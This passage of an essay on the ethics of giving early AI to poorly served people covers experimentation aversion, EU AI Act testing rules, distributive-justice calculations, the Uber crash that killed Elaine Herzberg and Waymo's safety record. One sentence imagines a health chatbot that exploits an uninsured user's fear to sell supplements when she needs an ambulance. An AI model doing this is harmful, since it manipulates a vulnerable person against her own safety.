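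Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute this reading. They argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worse of its two policies. They tested seven of the nine scenarios and argue that a corrected statistical analysis removes the effect in all seven. On their account, someone who dislikes one of the policies has an ordinary reason to object to an experiment that imposes it on half the patients.

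Some of Meyer and colleagues' own numbers fit this explanation. If nobody objects to both policies, you would expect the share who object to the experiment to be about as large as the shares who object to each policy added together:

| Percentage who object to | Policy A | Policy B | A and B added | The experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of driverless cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Recruiting health workers in poor countries | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
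| Relieving extreme poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

None of these experiments clearly attracts more objections than its two policies combined, so people may have no special dislike of experiments.

But the explanation doesn't fit another scenario well, in which a doctor prescribes either "drug A" or "drug B" for high blood pressure. Readers knew only that both drugs had official approval, so they had no reason to prefer one. They still objected to a randomized comparison more than the objections to each drug could account for. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) followed up the dispute in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* and concluded that people can object to an experiment while approving of both things it compares.

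The size of the effect is less certain. When Meyer and colleagues changed the story so that patients already got drug A or B depending on which doctor was free, the effect shrank by about a third. When they repeated that version with mobile phone users, the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

People who object may also have a better reason than the researchers allow. Patients trust a doctor to choose what is best for them, and a doctor who assigns treatment at random seems to have stopped trying. The worry is sensible when a doctor tailors treatment to each patient. But without an experiment, the doctor in the story gives every patient the same drug, so the patients in the experiment don't lose tailored treatment.

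An AI trial usually compares less equal options, such as AI with a human, or AI with no care. People can have good reasons to object to being in one group rather than the other, so the findings apply only partly to AI trials. Goodridge and Blackstock are consistent, because they oppose giving AI to homeless patients whether or not anyone calls it an experiment.

### The incentive to launch without a trial

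If these findings hold even in part, a company that wants to avoid criticism has an incentive to give its AI to everyone at once and avoid the word "experiment". Suppose a group of clinics treats 10,000 patients a year, treatment fails for 4% of them, and a new AI tool raises that to 5%. If every patient gets the tool, 500 treatments fail instead of 400. The managers may never notice the extra 100, because they have no comparison group and patients might have been sicker that year. If a lottery gives the tool to half the patients, about 250 treatments fail with it and 200 without it. The tool then causes about 50 extra failures that year instead of 100, and the clinics learn that they should stop using it, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

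The trial is better for the patients in every respect, but it is more likely to draw objections in the press. Meyer and colleagues warn that officials who expect such objections may skip the trial or run it in secret. The incentive to do so is probably strongest where patients have few alternatives, because they complain less and an untested launch can continue for longer. The remedy is to keep consent in trials and ask for the same information and the same right to refuse when a company launches an untested service for everyone.

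### Testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets rules for testing high-risk AI systems on real people before the systems go on the market. High-risk uses include deciding who gets welfare benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The company must first send a test plan to the national supervisory authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. The company is liable for any damage. It must report serious incidents and suspend the test if it can't fix the problem immediately. Any ethics review required by other laws must still take place.

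Article 61 of the EU AI Act, on consent, requires a company to explain a test's purpose, length and any inconvenience before it begins, and how to have the AI's decision reversed. People may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason and without any resulting detriment. Some police tests are exempt. For someone with few alternatives, the protection depends heavily on what "detriment" means. If a patient leaves the test and the only clinic nearby has nothing else to offer, she loses her care even though nobody has penalised her.

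The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, left Article 61 unchanged but extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. A new Article 60a lets countries permit similar tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. It still requires consent but no longer requires that people be able to reverse the AI's decisions, presumably because some outcomes, such as a collision, can't be reversed.

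The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the meantime, a company that tests a welfare algorithm on volunteers needs an approved plan and their written consent. If it skips the test and sells the algorithm to a welfare office, it doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk duties, though data protection and other laws still apply. Systems on sale before the deadline are exempt from those duties unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, European law therefore requires more of a company that tests its AI than of one that just launches it, which is similar to how people judged tests and launches in Meyer and colleagues' studies.

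### Exploiting vulnerability under Article 5

Article 60 also requires "appropriate" protection for test participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It doesn't mention poverty, so a homeless adult gets the same protection as anyone else.

Article 5 of the Act, which lists banned practices, does mention it. It prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if the AI materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendment added bans on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or depictions of child abuse, but it didn't change the ban on exploiting vulnerability.

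"Exploit" has a narrower meaning in this rule than in the philosophers' debate, because the AI must distort someone's behaviour. A free health chatbot would probably break the rule if it learned that a user was uninsured and afraid of hospital bills, then persuaded her to buy supplements when she needed an ambulance. A company probably would not break it by honestly describing a mediocre service to the same woman and profiting from her records because she has nowhere else to go. Even if the terms are unfair, she understands the offer and accepts it for a good reason, so nothing has distorted her behaviour.

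## How to divide risk and benefit between better-off and worse-off groups

A company that pays clinics fairly for their records, tells patients what it doesn't know about its AI, and lets them refuse it without penalty still has to decide who gets the service first. Errors that nobody has found yet will harm some of those people. Theories of distributive justice, which concern how to divide benefits and burdens among people, should help with this choice. Most of them give special weight to people who have less, which can be a reason to serve homeless patients before insured ones, but also a reason to keep an immature AI away from the worst off until other people have tried it.

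### Five views of who should go first

Philosophers usually compare these theories by giving each person a number for her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her overall. Nobody can measure welfare exactly, but the numbers make it easier to see where the theories disagree.

Utilitarians want the largest total benefit, so they would give an early AI to whichever group gains most from it on average, after subtracting the harm it does. That may be the worst-served group, but if insured patients gained more, a utilitarian would start with them.

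The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then adopt the difference principle, under which inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, 2024). A company could start with rich patients under this principle only if that were the best way to help poor ones, for example because the rich patients' payments would fund a cheaper version.

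People dispute whether the difference principle applies to a single product. Rawls meant it for the basic structure of society, roughly its main political and economic institutions, so a society with a fair tax system can still contain shops that serve only the rich. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some philosophers count only institutions that can legally coerce people, which excludes private companies, while others count any institution that affects people's lives profoundly enough. On the broader reading, an AI that became the only primary care in a region might qualify, but an acne app would not. A national health service is a more natural candidate, and *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service* considers whether Rawls's principles could guide one. But *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, points out that Rawls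 himself did not use the veil of ignorance to allocate health care.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the priority view famous in a 1991 lecture. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of whether other people have more. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) compares this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb but would find it just as hard if nobody were below them.

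Sufficientists care most about whether people have enough. In a common version of this view, gains to people below some threshold take absolute priority over gains to people above it. A sufficientist would therefore offer a reliable AI to people below the threshold first, but would worry about offering them an unreliable one that might push them further down.

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, so they have a reason to prefer whichever launch narrows the gap. The best-known problem for this view is the levelling down objection. If an AI harmed well-served patients and helped nobody, egalitarians would have to call the resulting increase in equality an improvement in one respect. In Parfit's example, some people are partly blind, and then everyone becomes completely blind. He did not think the objection was decisive,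 but it is one of his main reasons for preferring the priority view.

### How priority for the worst off can count against them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the usual formula for the priority view:

value of an outcome = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

Here *w*₁ is the first person's welfare, *w*₂ the second person's, and so on. The function *g* is strictly increasing, so more welfare is always better. It is also strictly concave, so each extra point of welfare adds less value than the one before. A utilitarian would leave out *g* and just add up the welfare.

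The natural logarithm is a convenient choice for *g*. With logarithms, raising someone from 40 to 50 adds 0.22, while raising someone from 80 to 90 adds only 0.12.

Suppose a woman who gets poor medical care has a welfare of 40. An early AI has a 0.9 probability of raising it by 10, perhaps by catching an infection in time, and a 0.1 probability of lowering it by 39, perhaps by mistaking a heart attack for indigestion. A man who gets good care starts at 80. The AI has a 0.9 probability of raising his welfare by 2, because it adds little to the care he already has, and a 0.1 probability of lowering it by only 5, because his doctor corrects most of its mistakes before they do much damage.

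| | Badly served woman | Well-served man |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare without the AI | 40 | 80 |
| Expected welfare with the AI | 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1 = 45.1 | 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 75 = 81.3 |
| Logarithm without the AI | 3.69 | 4.382 |
| Expected logarithm with the AI | 0.9 × ln 50 + 0.1 × ln 1 = 3.52 | 0.9 × ln 82 + 0.1 × ln 75 = 4.398 |

The woman's expected welfare rises by 5.1 and the man's by 1.3, so a utilitarian would start with her. But if welfare is weighted logarithmically, her expected value falls from 3.69 to 3.52, while his rises slightly. Someone who gives this much priority to the worst off should offer the AI to the man but not the woman.

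This is because the AI's worst mistake would leave her far worse off than she is now, at a level where each point of welfare counts for a great deal. Her fall from 40 to 1 subtracts 3.69 and her rise from 40 to 50 adds 0.22, so it takes more than 16 successes to make up for one disaster, and the AI provides only nine.

A modest improvement in the worst outcome reverses the result. If a mistake leaves her at 10 instead of 1, perhaps because an outreach worker comes back and gets her to hospital, her expected value rises to 3.75. Her gain is then about four times the man's, and she should go first. The break-even point is a worst outcome of about 5.4. The company could also make the worst outcome rarer without making it less severe. The AI then becomes worth offering her once the chance of disaster drops below about 5.7%.

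The result also depends on how much priority the worst off get. The priority view includes many rankings, one for each choice of *g*. With square roots, which flatten more gently than logarithms, the woman's value rises from 6.32 to 6.46, about twice the man's gain, so she goes first even though the AI is as dangerous as before. Appealing to priority for the worst off therefore doesn't support either policy until the company or critic making the appeal also says how much priority they mean and how bad they expect the AI's worst mistakes to be.

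The other theories divide too. Suppose the woman and the man each belong to a large group of people like themselves, the groups are equally big, and the AI's errors strike individuals at random:

| View | Comparison | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | An average gain of 5.1 for the badly served, 1.3 for the well served | The badly served |
| Difference principle, applied to the average prospects of the worst-off group | 45.1 if they go first, 40 if they don't | The badly served |
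| Priority view with logarithms | A loss of 0.17 for the badly served, a gain of 0.016 for the well served | The well served |
| Sufficiency, with "enough" set at 30 | One in ten of the badly served would fall below the threshold, and none of the well served | The well served |
| Equality between the groups' averages | A gap of 34.9 if the badly served go first, 41.3 if the well served do | The badly served |

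Some of these answers depend on whom you compare. The egalitarian answer is based only on averages, but the launch would also open a 49-point gap among the badly served, between those the AI helped and those it harmed. The average difference between two people picked at random from the whole population would barely change, from 20 to 19.7. The difference principle would give a different answer if you applied it to the individuals who end up worst off, since one badly served person in ten ends up at 1.

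A rule called leximin is stricter still. It compares the worst-off person under each option, and moves to the second worst off only to break a tie. It would forbid both launches, because either one would leave somebody worse off than if the company had launched nothing. That is a good reason to doubt leximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a case in which leximin requires using a pill to keep one slightly worse-off person's headaches from getting slightly worse, even if the pill could instead cure any number of people of a serious chronic disease.

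### Judging a risk by prospects or by results

The calculation for the badly served woman took the logarithm of each welfare level she might end up with, 50 or 1, and then averaged the logarithms. Philosophers call this ex post judgement. Ex ante judgement gives the worst off the same priority but looks at people's prospects beforehand. It averages her welfare first, which gives 45.1, and then takes the logarithm, which is 3.81. Since that is higher than 3.69, an ex ante prioritarian would offer her the AI, while an ex post prioritarian would not.

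The economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known reason for caring about prospects in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain it with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. A hospital could toss a coin or simply give the kidney to the first patient:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
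| Don't toss | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

However the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney, and it is equally good for either to have it. So if only results matter, the two policies are equally good. Most people still think the coin is fairer, because it gives the second patient a chance.

The philosopher John Broome replied that fair treatment is part of the result. A patient who loses a fair lottery is in a different position from one the hospital passed over, so the lottery produces better results when they are described fully. Bradley and Stefánsson think there is some truth in this, but doubt that it settles how to describe the results without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which people can value a chance for its own sake.

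Another objection is that once the coin has landed, the loser has no chance left, so fairness seems to require another toss, and then another. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) mentions a reply by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal that decisions can take account of the past, so a patient who has already had a fair chance has no claim to a second toss. This seems right, so a health ministry that can afford to put an AI in only half its clinics can hold one lottery and stick to the result.

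Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve also challenge ex post judgement in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), arguing that the priority view goes wrong when only one person's interests are at stake. In a version of their example, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe impairment or a slight one, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. Treatment A would leave her with a well-being of 4 or 7, and treatment B with 2 or 10. B is better for her on average, at 6 compared with 5.5. But an ex post prioritarian who values each outcome at its square root has to give her A, because the average is then 2.32 for A and 2.29 for B.

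Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores a good reason to choose B: it gives Anandi better prospects, and nobody else is involved. The case would be different if one person were certain to develop the severe impairment and another the slight one, because helping one would mean leaving the other untreated. The woman with welfare of 40 could make the same complaint as Anandi. If the AI raises her expected welfare to 45.1, she may fairly ask why someone else's theory of justice should stop her from using it.

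One answer is that the average outcome may be a poor guide to what is good for the patient. A sensible person might give a one in ten chance of catastrophe more than a tenth of the weight in her decision. If she values her own possible outcomes on a logarithmic scale, she will turn the AI down for her own sake, and the conflict disappears. But patients differ in how they feel about risk, so this is a reason to describe the worst outcome to them and ask whether they accept the risk.

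### Adam, Bill and a thousand patients

Ex post judgement becomes more persuasive when many people face the same risk. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both the same one of two medicines. The first leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment, a condition rated 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, rated 0.65, and each boy has an equal chance of either outcome.

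The second medicine gives each boy an expected 0.825, so a guardian who cared only about one of them, Adam or Bill, would choose it. But Teresa knows that one of them will end up at 0.65. If she knew which, she would choose the first medicine, since she thinks it more important to help the child who would be worse off. Because she would do so whichever boy it was, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now.

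Parfit reached a similar conclusion. Suppose Tom and Ted have welfare levels of 10 and 80, but you don't know which is which. You can raise the worse-off man from 10 to 20 or the better-off man from 80 to 91. Each man's expected welfare is 50 if you help the worse-off man and 50.5 if you help the better-off one. Parfit would still help the worse-off man, despite the lower expected welfare for both, because this is certain to benefit the one who needs it most.

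A real case like this arose in 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It had judged that for each woman the expected harms, such as the worry and discomfort of follow-up tests, modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet routine screening would have greatly helped the few who had an undiagnosed cancer and would otherwise be among the worst off.

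Early AI launches often have the same structure. If 1,000 people in the badly served woman's position use the AI, and its errors are independent of each other, about 900 of them will rise to 50 and about 100 will fall to 1. The company doesn't know who will be harmed, but it can be almost certain that some people will be. Like Teresa, it can't defend its decision only by pointing to everyone's good prospects. With logarithmic weights, the launch does more harm than good whoever the 100 turn out to be.

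But a company with full information could also do better by giving the AI to the 900 and keeping it from the 100. Teresa can't do this, because her medicine goes to both boys or neither. So for a company, the argument is partly a reason to learn more about who is at risk.

Errors may also affect everyone at once, since every clinic may run the same software. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) defends a rule that treats shared errors differently from independent ones. For each possible outcome, you find the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then average those levels, weighted by probability. With logarithms and independent errors, the mixture of 900 people at 50 and 100 at 1 is as good as everyone having 33.8. That is below 40, so the company should not launch. If instead there is a 90% chance that the AI works for all 1,000 people and a 10% chance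 that a hidden fault harms them all, the average is 45.1 and the launch is acceptable.

The rule favours the shared risk because everyone ends up equal. This is hard to accept for AI, since many people would be more alarmed by a one in ten chance of ruining a whole district than by the near-certainty of harming a tenth of it. Counting the better-off people elsewhere in the country can reverse the answer, because a disaster in the district would increase inequality between them. A shared fault also has a practical advantage, since a company can detect it by starting with a few dozen people.

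### Whether a fair chance can justify a foreseeable loss

The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging a policy by each person's prospects, even when someone is sure to lose. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children if doctors do nothing. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. Many loving parents would still choose the second vaccine for their own child, and Frick thinks this makes the choice justifiable to every child. But he would require the first vaccine if the doctors knew in advance which children would die, since those children would then have no chance of benefiting from the second.

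Frick's argument seems right about the vaccine, and it shows that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reasoning is incomplete. People constantly accept small risks of terrible outcomes for ordinary benefits, as when they drive to see a friend. If a planner could never accept a foreseeable loss to someone, hospitals could not offer routine surgery. But the AI example is very different, because the AI carries a risk of one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 for the second vaccine, and the people who use it are already badly off.

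A chance is also less fair than it looks if the company could have found out who would lose. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 badly served people have no phone, and that 80 of the 100 disasters happen to them because they can't call anyone when they get worse:

| | People | Disasters | Expected welfare with the AI | Expected logarithm with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a phone | 800 | 20 | 48.8 | 3.81 |
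| Without a phone | 200 | 80 | 30.4 | 2.35 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 45.1 | 3.52 |

Without the AI, everyone has a welfare of 40, the logarithm of which is 3.69. So the AI is a good bet for people with phones and a bad one for people without, whether you judge by prospects or by results. The two methods disagreed only because the company had treated both groups as one, telling people without phones that their chance of disaster was one in ten when it was four in ten.

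Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also argue that if Teresa could easily find out which boy a medicine would harm and didn't, she couldn't justify the result to him by saying that nobody had known. A company that could easily ask who has a phone, but doesn't, can't offer that justification to the people it harms either.

A fair chance of benefiting can justify a foreseeable loss, but only if each person's expected outcome is better with the AI than without it, given what the company could reasonably learn about people like her. The company must also have taken the affordable steps to make the loss rarer or less severe. These conditions rule out the arrangement that critics of early AI fear most, in which one group, such as homeless patients, faces the risk of errors while another, such as insured patients, gets most of the benefit. A homeless patient whom the AI harms under that arrangement never had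 an equal chance of gaining, so such a chance can't justify her loss.

### What people choose without knowing their place

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil of ignorance would protect the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the highest average. Political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested these predictions with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. They describe 98 experiments in *Choosing Justice* (1992). In the basic design, five students discussed several principles for dividing income and had to agree on one. The experimenters then picked a distribution of incomes that fitted the principle and randomly assigned each student a place in it, which determined how much money the student took home.

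Both predictions were wrong. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximize the lowest income, and ten chose to maximize the average. About three quarters chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. One student wanted to be rich, but not to feel that other people were going hungry. A guaranteed minimum was about equally popular in all three countries, though the Polish groups set it much higher, at an average of $19,733 a year compared with $10,000 to $11,000 in North America.

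In the worked example, a minimum of 10 would rule out the launch to badly served people until the company could stop the AI's mistakes from leaving anyone at 1. It would then allow the launch, because that gives the highest average. The rule is attractive but harder to apply to medicine than to money, because a government can top up a low income afterwards but can't do anything for a patient who has died.

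Later experiments seem to contradict each other. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman report seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Participants who first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the people affected by a decision made more utilitarian choices than those who did not. The choices included a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about driverless cars and a real decision between a more and a less effective charity.

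During the Covid-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, 2021). Older participants tended to oppose this, but most of them supported it after imagining that they didn't know their own age.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found more support for helping the worst off. In five studies, they recruited 2,508 people to play a game about harvesting trees. Each participant was one of four players with fields of unequal quality, and the other three were really computer programs. An AI assistant could help some of the players. Participants chose whether it should collect as many trees as possible, by helping the players with the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged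 players. Some participants knew which field they had and others didn't.

People who didn't know their field were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high, a difference that would raise 40% support to about 63%. The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. The effect on the first choice was no longer clear in the fifth study, which labelled the two rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the wording may explain part of the effect in the other studies.

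The results can be reconciled. People seem to care about both the total benefit and the worst off, and the options they are given determine which concern shows in their choices. Huang and colleagues mostly offered a choice between helping more people and helping fewer, and an impartial person has an obvious reason to help more. Weidinger and colleagues offered a choice between getting the largest harvest and helping the poorest players, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer let people combine the two aims.

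None of these experiments quite tests the problem of early AI. The assistant in the harvesting game could fail to help a player, but it couldn't ruin anyone's field. People willing to send a reliable assistant to the poorest player might not send one that destroys one in ten of the fields it enters.

In more relevant experiments, economists asked onlookers whether to redistribute money between the winners and losers of a lottery. Onlookers accepted more inequality if the losers had chosen to enter, even when avoiding the lottery would have been unreasonably expensive. If people think this way about medicine, they may blame a patient for using an AI that harmed her, even though her only alternative was to go without care.

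### From what people choose to what is fair

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. The findings do show that some opposition to the greater good comes from self-interest, as it did among older participants in the ventilator case. An objection deserves less weight if it disappears when people set aside their own age.

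But the method assumes part of its conclusion. Someone who imagines an equal chance of being Adam or Bill treats the two boys' lives as two possible futures of one person. She can then accept a severe impairment for one in return for perfect sight for the other, as she might gamble with her own sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the veil for this reason, since Bill gets nothing from Adam's good luck. If they are right, a veil experiment can show that people are impartial without showing that they are fair.

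The choice of participants also limits this evidence. Frohlich and Oppenheimer recruited university students, and Weidinger and colleagues recruited people in Britain who had already completed at least 200 online studies. A student can imagine having a low income, but probably has little idea what being ill in a tent is like. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence can't settle a moral question, and suggest testing a wider range of principles, applications and cultures.

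A company or a health ministry can still learn from such experiments which rules people are likely to keep supporting after they learn their own position. The experiments would be more useful if researchers asked people who might become first users to make the choice, and gave them accurate figures for the worst outcome. Homeless patients might accept a 1 in 10 risk of disaster that the priority view with logarithms rules out, or refuse a 1 in 100 risk that a utilitarian would welcome. A company would have a hard time defending a risk that most of them had turned down, though their answers wouldn't prove that the launch was fair.

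## Autonomous transport, its riders and its bystanders

A clinic can ask its patients whether they accept the risks of an AI, but nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the risks of a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, on their street. The riders choose to take it, and some benefit more than others: a blind man going to work gains independence, while an office worker who could have driven gains a little convenience. A woman crossing the road may gain nothing from either trip, though the car could kill her. She isn't a first user, because she receives no service, but undiscovered errors can harm her as well as the riders.

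### Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and homeless. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over if something went wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and a few months earlier Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining operator was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

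Herzberg got no benefit from the drives that Uber was learning from. This fault was also especially likely to hurt people like her, because people without a car or a home spend more time on foot beside fast roads. People with few alternatives can therefore be more exposed to an AI they never use.

### When a driver may put a pedestrian at risk

Like operators of autonomous vehicles, human drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking their permission. If imposing any risk on people required their consent, nobody could drive to work. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed instead that the risk must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. Ordinary traffic roughly meets this condition for people who drive. It meets it less clearly for people who never drive, though they too depend on ambulances and deliveries.

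On this view, a robotaxi is easiest to defend to a pedestrian if it replaces a human driver who was more likely to hit her. She then benefits without ever riding in it. But the comparison fails if the robotaxi adds a trip instead of replacing one. If autonomous cars hit 10% fewer pedestrians per mile, but cheap rides lead people to travel 11% further, about as many pedestrians are hit as before.

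Neither defence applies to Uber's test car, because nobody had shown that it was as safe as a human driver and its trip that night did not replace another journey.

### RAND's argument against waiting

Regulators still have to decide how much safer than a human driver is safe enough. "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect", said Mark Rosekind in 2016, when he ran the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published by the research institute RAND. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated how many lives could be lost by waiting.

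RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares a policy that allows autonomous cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covers 500 scenarios, which differ in when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve. Over 15 years, the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly every scenario, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

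A much simpler calculation shows where such numbers come from. If *D* is the number of people who would die in a year with only human drivers, *a* the share of miles that autonomous cars drive, and *s* how much safer they are, then

deaths in a year = *D* × (1 − *as*).

Suppose *D* is 35,000. Under the early policy, autonomous cars drive 10% of miles for five years and are 10% safer, which saves 350 lives a year. They then drive 40% of miles for ten years and are 60% safer, which saves 8,400 lives a year, for a total of 85,750 over 15 years. Under the waiting policy, the cars arrive after ten years, are 75% safer, and drive 10% of miles for the remaining five, which saves 13,125 lives over the same 15 years.

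Only 2% of the lives saved by the early policy are saved in the years when the cars are barely better than human drivers. Nearly all the rest depend on the assumption that selling the cars early makes them improve and spread sooner. If supervised test drives could improve the cars just as fast, keeping them off the market for the first five years would lead to 1,750 more deaths, plus any later deaths from slower adoption.

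The argument also assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. US traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 20 billion miles before its record of deaths was likely to show it. Regulators can use injuries and minor crashes as evidence sooner, but a car that avoids small collisions well could still have an unusual fault that kills. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car 10% safer than average may be no improvement for someone who would otherwise ride with a careful driver or take the bus.

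Even if the totals are right, they don't show who is saved. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths, 800 of people in vehicles and 200 of pedestrians and cyclists. Over the same distance, an autonomous fleet causes 640 deaths of people in vehicles and 260 of pedestrians and cyclists. The permissive policy would allow the fleet because it causes 10% fewer deaths overall, but 60 more pedestrians and cyclists would die while 160 fewer people in vehicles would.

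Some of those pedestrians would be people like Herzberg who never ride in the cars. A fairer threshold would also require the cars to be no more dangerous than human drivers to each main group of road users. This rule could cause more deaths than it prevents, as it would in this example if it kept the whole fleet off the road. But a company usually has other options, such as keeping the cars away from streets with many pedestrians until it has fixed the fault.

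### What the crash data show

By 2026 one company had driven far enough to test these worries. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of what human drivers would have caused over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its rates imply roughly these numbers:

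| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did, compared with 82% fewer injury crashes overall. At these rates, the cars would have to drive about 13 times as far as the human drivers they replaced before they injured as many pedestrians. So pedestrians, who seemed likely to bear the risk without benefiting, have benefited substantially, at least on average and in these cities.

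Waymo compiled the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires, and it publishes the list so others can check it. The estimate for human drivers involves some judgment because Waymo adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's advantage is large enough that it could remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

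The comparison's bigger limits concern where the cars drove. It leaves out freeways, and analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record also covers only Waymo's cars, so it doesn't show that a competitor's cars are safe. Nor does it show that Waymo's cars are safe in a snowstorm.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo started offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. The following June it recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might drive into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem returned, with Waymo's cars entering closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more doing so on 9 November.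 Another car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, but it has no final remedy yet. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes.

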